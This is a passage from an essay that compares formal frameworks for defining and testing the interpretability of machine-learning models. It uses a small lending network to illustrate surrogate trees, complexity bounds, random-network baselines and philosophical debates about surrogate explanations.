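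Information invariance also has a gap, because the decision itself qualifies as Z. The decision has an entropy of only 0.95 bits, loses no relevant information and produces a two-row table in which "approve" leads to "approve". A reader could pass that check without knowing that income and savings matter. Barbiero and colleagues exclude trivial models whose output copies a single input, but that exclusion doesn't apply here because the lender's decision depends on both the income and savings bands. The difficult step is now the one from X to Z, and none of the four conditions seems to require the reader to understand it.

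### Translations that preserve meaning

A translation can also be wrong. The condition that deals with this, concept-closure invariance, relies on a definition of "concept" from formal concept analysis. A concept is a set of sentences T paired with a set of objects M. M contains exactly the objects for which all the sentences in T are true, and T contains exactly the sentences that are true of everything in M.

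In this example, the objects are the 16 applicants, and the three sentences are "high income" (band 2 or 3), "high savings" (band 2 or 3) and "approved". "High income" is true of eight applicants, and neither of the other sentences is true of all eight, so "high income" and those eight applicants form a concept. Four applicants have both high income and high savings. The network approves all four, so their concept must also include "approved".

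A translation is sound if the new sentence is true of the same objects as the old one. If income band 2 starts at $40,000, translating "high income" as "earns at least $40,000" is sound. Translating it as "high savings" is not sound, because only four of the eight applicants have high savings.

This condition can reveal a mistake that checking the reader's predictions would not. Because the network treats the two bands alike, a reader who takes the first number for savings and the second for income will still predict all 16 decisions correctly. Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that judges whether digits are even swaps its internal labels for "zero" and "one". The two routes still agree, and Barbiero and colleagues say that only additional information can settle which label means what. For the lender, that information would be a record of which applicants have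 high incomes.

Some models meet the condition by design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "red" or "round", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Even a decision tree fails the condition if it tests individual pixels, because a single pixel doesn't correspond to anything in the reader's vocabulary.

### Models that the reader can reason about

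Someone can still predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves. Structural invariance therefore requires the model to share the structural properties of the reader's mental models. If a reader can reason only about weighted sums, the model has to be a weighted sum.

Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a student, a researcher and a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model computes a score and converts it into a probability of "yes". The score is α higher when exactly one input is 1 than when neither or both are. The student can use only weighted sums of the inputs. Matching the model when one input is 1 requires a weight of α on each input, which makes the student's score 2α too high when both are 1. The researcher can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Giving this term a weight of −2α corrects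 the error. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

The formal version of this condition doesn't fully capture the reason for introducing it. The 2026 paper defines a model as a conditional distribution, the probability of each output given each input. The lender's network, a stored table of its 16 decisions and the six-test tree that copies it all have the same conditional distribution, so they are the same model under this definition. A condition on that model can't show how any of the three reaches its answers.

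Barbiero and colleagues are stricter in their prose than in their formal definition. They want a model "drawn from a hypothesis class that the target user can reason about", and they rule out unconstrained neural networks because these could compute almost anything. By that standard, the lender's network fails for every officer, even though it meets the formal definition for any officer who can add.

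### What somebody still has to supply

Barbiero and colleagues say the properties that define Hm are "assumed to be given", and they fix the translations before applying the test. Both choices affect the result for the lender's network.

| What the reader can do | What the translation supplies | Most applicants matched |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and compare the total with a threshold | Each band separately | 16 of 16 |
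| Compare one number with a threshold | Each band separately | 12 of 16 |
| Compare one number with a threshold | The total of the two bands | 16 of 16 |

In the last row the translation does the adding, so the reader who failed before now passes. This may be reasonable, since a lender that printed a "total band" on every file would make its decisions easier to follow. But a translation could also run the whole network and give the reader its decision, which the reader would only have to repeat. The 2025 paper accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and mental model.

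A similar problem arises when matching a network's internal workings to a higher-level account. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Sutter and colleagues that any account can be matched to any network if one doesn't assume that the network represents concepts linearly.

Once someone has fixed the translation and Hm, whether the condition holds is a matter of fact. An inspector could confirm every row of the table above without asking either reader how clear the network seemed. Confirming that Hm describes a real person would be harder, because a reader who matches 12 of 16 applicants may be unable to add or may not have thought of adding. So whoever runs the test can choose the reader and the translation, but has to find out by experiment what that reader can reason about.

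The definition also ignores effort, which is the only thing I_A measures. An officer who needs an hour per applicant still meets the definition if she is always right.

### Scoring an explanation for one person

Barbiero and colleagues list Watson and Floridi's explanation game (2021) among earlier efforts that provide no formal framework for verifying interpretability. That seems too harsh, because the game gives each explanation three numerical scores for a specified person, and one of the scores depends on what that person wants.

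The game has two players. Alice wants to know why a model gave a particular output, and Bob, who can query the model as often as he likes, helps her. Alice first states the output she expected or wanted instead, the level of detail she can use, the actions open to her, the causes she suspects and how likely she thinks each one is. She also states how much each combination of action and cause would be worth to her. Bob fits a simpler model to the original's answers, usually around her case. Alice then asks what would happen if various inputs were different, until she feels able to answer such questions herself. The scores are:

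- **Accuracy:** the error of Bob's model when compared with the original.
- **Simplicity:** the error of Alice's predictions when compared with Bob's model.
- **Relevance:** the expected value to Alice of her best available action, once she has updated her beliefs.

If Bob gives Alice the two-test tree and the players consider all 16 applicants, his error is 2/16. If she then mispredicts the tree's answer for one applicant, her error is 1/16.

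These two errors correspond to two checks in the 2025 paper. Barbiero and colleagues argue that surrogates complicate interpretability, because an analyst has to compare the network with the surrogate and then the surrogate with the reader. That is true, but these two checks can be easier than comparing the network with the reader directly. A computer can compare the network with the tree without involving a reader, and a tree with three leaves is easy for Alice to learn.

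The relevance score exists because an explanation can be accurate and simple but useless. For example, a bank might lend only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law prohibits discrimination by race but not by wealth. It refuses a poor black applicant and tells her the reason was her finances. This is true, since she would have got the loan if she were wealthy. But she would also have got it if she were white, so her race is an equally true and simple explanation.

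The two explanations differ in what she can do with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suing the bank is worth 5 to her if race decided the case and −1 if wealth did, and that not suing is worth 0. If the first explanation convinces her that wealth was the cause, her best action is not to sue, which is worth 0. If the second convinces her that race was the cause, her best action is to sue, which is worth 5. The second explanation scores higher on relevance and equally on the other two measures, so it is better for her. Inference equivariance has no term for what the reader wants to do, so it does not capture this difference.

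The relevance score has a weakness, however, because it depends on Alice's own beliefs after the explanation. An explanation that wrongly convinced her she would win a lawsuit would also score well on relevance, and only the accuracy score would count against it.

The players will almost surely reach a set of explanations that they can't improve on one score without losing on another, provided that both players' models come from classes of limited complexity, every what-if question has a unique answer, and Alice is perfectly rational. Even then, the best explanations may not be good enough for her. The game requires more information about the reader than Barbiero and colleagues' conditions do, but once she has supplied it, anyone can calculate the scores.

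### Meanings for a model's parts

The frameworks so far compare answers. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, start from a model's parts instead. They draw a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes for the processes that connect them. They keep this structure separate from its implementation, the function each box computes.

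An interpretation is a pair of mappings from the model to a collection of "human-friendly" terms. The abstract mapping names wires and boxes, and the concrete one gives meanings to particular values and functions. Either mapping can leave parts out, but they must agree where both apply to the same part. If every wire and box has a meaning, the interpretation is complete and the model is "compositionally interpretable".

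For the lender's network, the abstract mapping would name the first input "income band" and the output "decision". The concrete mapping would map a first input of 3 to "top income band" and an output of 1 to "approve". Neither neuron has an obvious name, so the interpretation is partial. The six-test tree makes the same 16 decisions, but its interpretation is complete because each box is a test such as "is the income band at least 2?". This notation can therefore distinguish the network from the tree, unlike Ciatto and colleagues' notation and the conditional distributions in the 2026 paper.

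The definition by Tull and colleagues depends on the reader through its collection of terms. They admit that it is not fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term human-friendly and leave that to the researcher, the user or the person receiving the explanation.

They also argue that a huge rule-based model is as interpretable as a small one if every part has a meaning, although people may need software to trace its decisions. On this view, the 199-leaf tree for a lender with 100 bands is completely interpretable. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents would probably have disagreed, since they rated trees with more leaves as harder.

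The definition also allows empty descriptions. Somebody could label neuron A "a mathematical function", which is true, but the officer would learn nothing from it. Gauderis and colleagues, who build on this work, require a description detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. "Three times the income band, minus the savings band, plus 3" would meet this requirement.

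Among descriptions that pass, they prefer the shortest overall. They divide the length into an objective cost, for specifying the parts and their connections, and a subjective cost, for relating each part to concepts the reader already has. Breaking a model into simpler parts improves the explanation only if

the fall in the objective cost ≥ the rise in the subjective cost.

For the lender with 100 bands, a single box that lists every decision needs 10,000 bits, one for each combination of bands. Replacing it with two boxes, "add the bands" and "is the total at least 99?", might reduce that to 100 bits. The change is an improvement unless the subjective cost of understanding the two boxes is over 9,900 bits higher than that of the list, which seems very unlikely for an officer who can add. But Gauderis and colleagues give no way to measure subjective cost for an actual person.

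Instead, they guarantee that if the objective cost ranks models in the same order as their difficulty for the reader, any change that shortens the objective description also improves the explanation. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the two rankings match, which somebody would have to establish by testing readers.

### What becomes of Murphy's claim

According to Barbiero and colleagues, Murphy's conclusion rests on the common observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They accept this observation but deny that it rules out a definition, since three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a human.

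Whether this refutes Murphy depends on what "universal" means. A single formula can include the reader as a variable and give different results for different readers. "Within reach" has one definition, although the same shelf is within reach of some people and not others. In that sense, a universal definition of interpretability is possible. But if a universal definition must give the same result for every reader, none of these frameworks provides one or is meant to. Barbiero and colleagues have described their work both ways, calling their definition "not universal" in 2025 and saying in 2026 that their conditions account for different users "without abandoning mathematical universality".

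Even in the weaker sense, the field has several formal definitions, and they classify the same case differently. For an officer who can add but can't make sense of the weights, the lender's network meets the formal conditions of the 2026 paper. Under Tull and colleagues' definition, it is only partially interpretable, because she has no name for either neuron. The explanation game doesn't classify the network until somebody offers her an explanation and she says what she wants it for.

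Murphy is therefore right that researchers have no agreed definition, but these frameworks weaken his case that they will never have one. To agree on a definition, researchers would have to decide whether a reader must understand a model's parts or only predict its answers, and none of the proofs in these papers is relevant to that choice.

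## What can be settled without a reader

Barbiero and colleagues need a description of the reader before they can judge whether the lender's network is interpretable. Other theorists leave the reader out and compare only the model and the surrogate. They ask how simple a surrogate can be without making mistakes, and whether one surrogate fits a model better than all the others.

### Simplicity measured in bits

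Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model f as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation g as another function that approximates it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g on a fixed reference computer. For a complexity limit k, the lowest error that any explanation within the limit can reach or approach is

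ε_f(k) = inf { 𝓔(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }.

The error 𝓔 can be the largest disagreement on any input or the average disagreement over a population. Raising k never increases ε_f(k), because a higher limit allows every explanation that a lower one does.

Short explanations are scarce. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs are at most k bits long, so they compute fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ functions. The lender could have any of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, policies for its 16 applicants. Programs of up to 10 bits can compute at most 2,047 of them, about 3%.

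Rao's central theorem is that an explanation g must differ from the model f on at least one input if g's complexity is lower than f's by more than a certain constant. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be higher than K(g).

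The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds, because K(f) measures the complexity of the function, not the size of the file that stores it. A network with a billion weights might compute only "approve if income plus savings is at least 3". Its complexity would be very low, and that one-line rule would be a perfect surrogate. The theorem rules out only exact explanations shorter than the shortest exact one. For a large network in use, nobody knows how much shorter than the weights the shortest one would be.

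A further theorem shows that an explanation that is too simple must have an error at least as large as the smallest possible difference between a correct output and a wrong one, which is 1 for yes-or-no decisions. But the proof covers only worst-case error, which is a crude measure here because it equals 1 both for the two-test tree, which is wrong about two of the lender's applicants, and for a tree that is wrong about all 16. The bound does not hold for average error, since a surrogate that is wrong about one applicant in a million has an average error of one in a million.

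### A model that is complicated where no data fall

The lender's network seems to be a counterexample to Rao's other claim, that any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero. If every applicant has savings band 3, the network approves all of them, so the rule "approve everyone" makes no errors on this population. The rule would be wrong about six of the 16 combinations, but nobody with those combinations applies.

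The lender's own rule is so short that "approve everyone" might not count as simpler on some reference computer. That doubt disappears in a larger example, where income and savings have 100 bands each and the model approves everyone in the top savings band. For the other 9,900 combinations, the model follows a table filled in by coin tosses. Nearly every such table takes close to 9,900 bits to describe. If all applicants are in the top savings band, "approve everyone" still matches the model exactly and takes only a few bits.

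Rao's proof includes a case for populations that leave out some inputs. It replaces f with a model f′ that agrees with f on the inputs that occur and follows a simple rule everywhere else. If a simple explanation had no average error, f′ would be simple too. Rao claims that a description of f′ plus corrections for the remaining inputs would then be a description of f shorter than K(f), which is a contradiction. But the proof doesn't show that the corrections are short. In the coin-toss example they amount to the whole table, so there is no contradiction.

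For average error, the relevant complexity is that of the simplest function that agrees with the model on the inputs that occur. One of Rao's later theorems, which fits this case better, concerns models whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. An analyst can approximate such a model by dividing the input space into a grid and giving each cell one output. If L is 1, each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the analyst tolerates an error of 0.1, this takes 64 cells for two features and about a trillion for ten. But the grid has to cover only the part of the space that the data occupy. If data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the exponent 10 instead of 1,000.

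These figures are upper limits, and many models need far less. A model that averages ten inputs, for example, needs only a one-line formula. Rao states a matching lower limit, but it can't hold for every model of this kind, because some always give the same output and a very short program can copy those exactly.

Rao tells regulators that no framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. That seems right if error means worst-case error and the models are complicated enough. But a regulator who cares about average error on actual applicants might get all three, depending on where those applicants fall among the model's possible inputs.

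Ignoring inputs that never occur has a drawback, though, because some explanations depend on them. Suppose each applicant's income and savings are equal, at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value is equally common. The lender's network and the rule "approve if income is at least 2" then make the same decision about every applicant. The usual version of SHAP, the method that scores each feature's contribution, combines one person's income with another's savings, so it also runs the model on applicants who don't exist. For an applicant whose income and savings are both 2, it gives the two features 0.25 each under the network, but gives income 0.5 and savings 0 under the rule.

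*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a class of models defined on a grid with data only along the diagonal, a SHAP explanation adds nothing to what the prediction already shows about decisions on actual data. Changing the model where no data fall could always produce the same scores.

### Short programs and readable ones

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return K(g) for every g. An analyst can show that an explanation is simple by writing a short program for it, but usually can't prove that no shorter program exists. A regulator who set a limit of k bits could therefore confirm that some explanations comply, but often couldn't prove that an explanation exceeds the limit.

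The measure also depends on the reference computer. Switching to another changes every K by at most a fixed constant, which Rao notes is negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but the lender's function isn't complex enough. Somebody could design a computer with a one-bit command for the lender's exact policy, and on that computer the policy would be simpler than the one-test tree.

A short program can still be hard to read. With 100 bands, the one-line rule and the 199-leaf tree compute the same function and so have the same complexity, but few officers would find them equally easy to read. A lender could also number its applicants and approve the nth one if the nth digit of π is even. That program would be short, but no officer could predict its decisions without a computer. Rao relates complexity to the mental effort of understanding a function, but leaves it to future research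 to find measures that better fit human thinking.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, use a more practical measure, the depth of a decision tree. An analyst first chooses which tests the tree may use. For any yes-or-no model and any reasonably simple set of tests, they prove that exactly one of three cases holds. The lender's rule can fall into each, depending on the tests and on how finely the lender measures:

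- **Tests on income only.** Some populations defeat every tree. If half the applicants have income 2 and savings 0 and the rest have income 2 and savings 1, any tree is wrong about half of them.
- **Tests on income or savings, in exact amounts of money.** For any one population, some tree is as accurate as the analyst likes. But no limit on depth works for all populations, because applicants can crowd ever more closely around the line between approval and refusal.
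- **Tests on income or savings, in four bands.** A tree with at most three tests on any path is exact for every population.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the last two. If the required accuracy alone limits the depth for every population, then a single depth is enough for every accuracy. The guarantee also covers all populations, so a tree can't meet it by ignoring regions where no data fall. Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find the tree. An analyst can at least count its depth, and Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer when they had to read further down a tree.

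### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Several surrogates can tie on simplicity and fidelity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such ties are common and help explain why researchers find convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis indicated that parts of its brain were responding to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance results.

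The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which standard methods still produced plausible explanations of such networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied one of these methods, the sparse autoencoder. It re-describes a network's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and researchers use automated scores to judge how interpretable those features are. In many of the settings they tested, features from random language models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

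A simple remedy is to run the same method on random copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. If B random copies are available, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal values. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer detected whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, because much of that information is already present in the words and remains after passing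 through random layers. In a third test, on the smaller language model Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the trained model clearly did better than its random copies in the final layers.

Some explanation methods do pass such tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a method that attributes an image classifier's decisions to parts of the picture. When the researchers randomised the last stage of a classifier trained on birds, its accuracy fell from 92% to 1.5%. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to about 0, as it should if the explanations depend on what the classifier learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

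The check has a narrower meaning for surrogate trees. An analyst could extract a tree from a random network and find that it closely matches the network's outputs. The tree would describe those outputs correctly, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned the tree's rule from loan records.

### The same tree in four populations

Random copies can expose a false finding, but they can't show which of several good explanations to prefer. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate that an analyst fits for a stated task. A task (μ, 𝓔, D) has three parts: μ is a distribution over questions about the model, 𝓔 is the set of candidate surrogates, and D measures how far a surrogate's answer is from the true one. The risk of a candidate e is its average error,

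L_μ(e) = 𝔼_{q∼μ} [ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ].

The residual risk is the lowest risk among the candidates. If it is high, no candidate explains the model well. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest risk, counting candidates as the same when they differ only in ways the analyst has agreed to ignore.

In the lender example, each question is "What does the network decide for this applicant?", the candidates are the six one-test trees, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The table shows how often each tree is right in four populations. Within each population, every kind of applicant is equally common.

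| Approve if | All 16 | Savings 0 or 1 | Savings 1 | Income equals savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is at least 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Income is at least 2 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Income is at least 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Savings are at least 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Savings are at least 2 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Savings are at least 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |

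Over all 16 applicants, four trees tie at 75%, so the residual risk is 0.25 and the task is not identifiable. Two test income and two test savings. An analyst who reported only one tree would give the officer a reason that another analyst could contradict with equal support. More data would not help, because the tie is exact.

Among applicants with savings of 0 or 1, "income at least 2" rises to 87.5% and "savings at least 2" falls to 62.5%. Income is now the better single test, although the network hasn't changed. "Income at least 3" also scores 87.5%, so there is still a tie. If every applicant has savings of 1, "income at least 2" is the only best test and matches the network exactly.

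More than one rule can fit perfectly. Where income always equals savings, an income rule and a savings rule are both right every time, and adding "approve if income plus savings is at least 3" to the candidates gives a three-way tie. Over all 16 applicants, that third rule would be the only perfect one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows more generally that when some candidate answers every question correctly, removing questions can only add to the list of perfect candidates, and adding questions can only shorten it. To break the tie, the analyst could ask about two people who never apply, one with income 2 and savings 0 and one with income 0 and savings 2. The network refuses both, which rules out the income rule and the savings rule.

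The result depends on having a perfect candidate. If the only candidates are the six one-test trees, none is perfect over all 16 applicants, and narrowing the population to savings band 1 turns a four-way tie into a single winner.

The best tree can also be unique by a margin too small to matter. Suppose the lender has 1,600 applicants, 100 of each kind, and two more arrive, one with income 3 and savings 0 and the other with income 1 and savings 0. "Income at least 2" becomes the unique best tree by one applicant, 75.03% to 74.97%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting uncertainty, such as a set of explanations that the data can't rule out. That seems more useful to an officer than reporting only the tree that came first.

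### Two neurons that do the same job

Ties also arise when researchers look inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, adapted here to lending. Suppose the lender built a new network in which neurons A and B each compute the correct decision, 1 for approve or 0 for refuse. The network approves if either neuron outputs 1. The candidate explanations are that A alone produces the decisions, that B alone does, that both do, or that neither does.

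Researchers often test such an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out. With B off, A still produces all 16 correct decisions, and with A off, B does too. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" therefore all have zero risk. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out "both" but leaves "A alone" and "B alone" tied. Any other preference that treats the two neurons alike also leaves them tied, because swapping the neurons doesn't change the network.

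Intervening on the neurons breaks the tie. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network approves everyone. The explanation "B alone" ignores A and predicts the usual decisions, so it is wrong about the six applicants whom the network normally refuses. Forcing B to 1 refutes "A alone" in the same way, leaving only "both". It is obvious here which neurons to force, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where backup routes may operate only on some inputs.

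*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that once a researcher has fixed μ, 𝓔 and D, the rest is an "objective inference problem". This holds in the lending example, because anyone can recompute the table, and analysts who disagree about a percentage can settle it by checking the network's decisions. When the task isn't identifiable, the objective answer is the whole set of tied explanations.

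### No best method for every neighbourhood

The dependence on the population is easiest to see in local explanations, because the analyst chooses a neighbourhood around one input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, fit a simple formula to the model near one input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

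This is why methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The lender's two neurons add up to twice the income band plus twice the savings band plus 6. For an applicant with income 3 and savings 0, a method based on small changes gives both features a score of 2, since one more band of either adds 2 to the total. A method that sets each feature to zero in turn scores income at 6 and savings at 0. The first method shows what would raise the total, and the second shows how much of the current total comes from each feature.

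Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, 𝒢) be the smallest worst-case error that any formula in the class 𝒢 can achieve on the model f. However well an explanation from 𝒢 fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d(f, 𝒢). They prove this by finding an input where the explanation has a large error and building a neighbourhood that includes that input. The lender's local rule for income band 1, "approve if savings are at least 2", makes no errors in that band but gives the wrong answer for half the applicants in band 3.

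The theorem places no limit on explanations when 𝒢 contains the model itself, because d(f, 𝒢) is then zero. For example, the rule "approve if income plus savings is at least 3" is right in every neighbourhood. So the theorem limits simple formulas for complicated models, but does not show that every explanation must fail somewhere.

In an experiment on life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues tested how well each method identified the features that a neural network hardly used. LIME and four related methods did best when the test replaced features with zero. Two methods based on gradients, which measure the effect of small changes, did best when the test added random noise. An evaluator's choice of test can therefore determine which method does best, perhaps without the evaluator realising it.

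A neighbourhood can also be full of records that no real person could have. Burger generated variations on records from a US census dataset by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A surrogate that fits such a neighbourhood may be faithful to the network's decisions about people who could not exist.

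Even an accurate local explanation may reveal little about other cases. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample further than the original prediction alone does. Whether an explanation is informative depends on the recipient's prior knowledge, which the researchers represent as a set of possible models.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in income band 1 and savings band 1, and tells him that savings band 2 would have been enough. If he already knows that the lender adds the two bands and compares the total with a threshold, he can work out the entire policy. If he knows nothing about the policy, 16,384 of the 65,536 possible policies are still consistent with what he was told, and he knows the decisions only for himself and for an applicant with the same income who is one savings band higher.

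Günther and colleagues prove that several common types of explanation are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. One is the anchor, a rule such as "95% of applicants in this range get the same decision as you". If incomes and savings are exact amounts of money and the model could be a decision tree of any depth, every applicant on any finite list of others might fall within the remaining 5%. An anchor is informative if it holds without exception. Both anchors and SHAP explanations become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. A lender could therefore make an explanation more useful by guaranteeing a limit on its model's complexity.

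### Where the task comes from

All these results depend on choices somebody has already made, like the ones an analyst makes when extracting a tree. A surrogate that suits one purpose may be poor for another. Suppose people use a one-test tree to decide whether to pay an application fee, and wrongly predicting approval costs them four times as much as wrongly predicting refusal. If each wrong prediction of refusal costs 1, the total cost over all 16 applicants is 13 for "income at least 1", 7 for "income at least 2" and 6 for "income at least 3". The last rule matches only ten of the network's decisions, fewer than the other two, but it never predicts approval for an applicant the network would refuse. The corresponding savings rules have the same costs, so "income at least 3" and "savings at least 3" are still tied for this purpose.

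The theorists mostly acknowledge this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no task is correct independently of a research purpose, and concedes that researchers could choose one that favours their preferred explanation. It proposes requiring them to report the choice. Rao suggests that regulators specify the relevant inputs, tolerable error and acceptable type of explanation separately for each purpose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes exact surrogates as matching the model throughout "the domain of interest", which also requires someone to decide what is of interest.

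A written purpose is easier to check than a reader's state of mind. An inspector who disagrees with the weight given to a false promise can change the number and recalculate without interviewing any applicants. But the purpose often includes an assumption about readers. The lender might limit the candidates to one-test trees because it believes its officers can't follow more than one test. Han and colleagues put all human preferences about readability into the choice of 𝒢, and say that it remains unclear what makes an explanation interpretable.

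*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of human usability from its framework because they focus on what people understand, not on fidelity to the system. It still recommends choosing candidates that people can simulate in their heads. The inspector could therefore confirm that "income at least 2" is among the best one-test trees for the lender's applicants, but she would have to try two tests with the officers to find out whether they could have managed them.

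## Whether a surrogate explains the model it copies

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant and sends him the path he followed through the two-test tree. The tree only imitates the network that made the decision. Rudin denies that such a path explains the decision and holds that such surrogates "must be wrong".

### Unnecessary or wrong

Rudin argues that if a surrogate were completely faithful to what the network computes, it would equal the network, and nobody would need the network any more. If the surrogate sometimes disagrees with the network, it misdescribes the network in those cases. In her example, a surrogate that agrees with its model 90% of the time gives wrong explanations 10% of the time, and someone who doesn't know which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

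The six-test tree always agrees with the network, so the lender could use the tree instead. The two-test tree is wrong about two of the 16 applicants.

Neither half of the argument seems decisive. If the lender replaced the network tomorrow, the six-test tree would still describe the network's decisions from last year, and the people refused might still want to know about them. Some exact copies, such as a tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves, are also useless as replacements. With the two-test tree, the lender's software could run both models on each applicant and send the tree's path only when the models agree. The two applicants whom the tree gets wrong would need another explanation, but nobody would receive a path that ends in the wrong decision.

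That check doesn't address what Rudin calls a more important misconception, that a surrogate with the right outputs must have the right reasons. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could match the model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model doesn't use race.

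Rudin thinks a surrogate may have misrepresented COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She would rather courts used an interpretable model from the start, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. Whether surrogates explain anything therefore matters mainly for networks that nobody knows how to replace with an equally accurate interpretable model.

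### False models that explain

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false, and some philosophers defend surrogates on that ground. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) discusses the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles never interact. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding terms for the interactions, which turn out to contribute almost nothing. The false assumption therefore draws attention to the fact that the interactions don't matter under those conditions. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

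The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME and similar methods also idealise. According to Sullivan's account of his argument, these methods simplify the model, identify the features that make a difference to a decision and focus on one causal pattern. A LIME formula for a refused loan misrepresents most of what the network computes, but it may correctly identify high debt as the factor that mattered most.

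The lender's local rule for income band 1, "approve if the savings band is at least 2", fits this description. It ignores income, which the network always uses. But everyone in the band has the same income, so only savings distinguish approved applicants from refused ones. Outside that band the rule can fail, much as the ideal gas law does at high pressure.

This reply shows that a surrogate can be false in some respects and still explain, but not that any particular surrogate does. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The simplification saved computing time but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas an analyst has no comparable theory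 of an opaque network. Her one advantage over the physicists is that she can run the network on any input.

### Understanding as successful use

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez also defends surrogates but denies that they are idealisations in either of the two usual senses. He focuses on "toy" surrogates, such as rule lists and small trees, that people without technical training can follow.

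Scientists make a Galilean idealisation when a calculation is too hard for now, and hope to restore the missing detail later. Nobody plans to do that with a surrogate tree, because restoring all the detail would turn it into the network it was meant to explain. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Páez argues that there is one correct set of these factors, whereas extraction can produce many equally accurate surrogates with different features and weights.

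The argument about Aristotelian idealisations seems too quick. Even if several surrogates fit equally well, an analyst can change one input at a time and see whether the network's decision changes. In the lender's network, the income and savings bands both make a difference. A one-test tree leaves one of them out, while the rule "approve if income plus savings is at least 3" keeps both and omits only the neurons' arithmetic. So some surrogates may qualify as Aristotelian idealisations even if most don't.

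Páez's own account doesn't rely on that argument. He holds that someone understands a model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do if things were different. A surrogate helps if it approximates the model's performance reasonably well and if user studies show that people can interpret it. Researchers often skip the user studies. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

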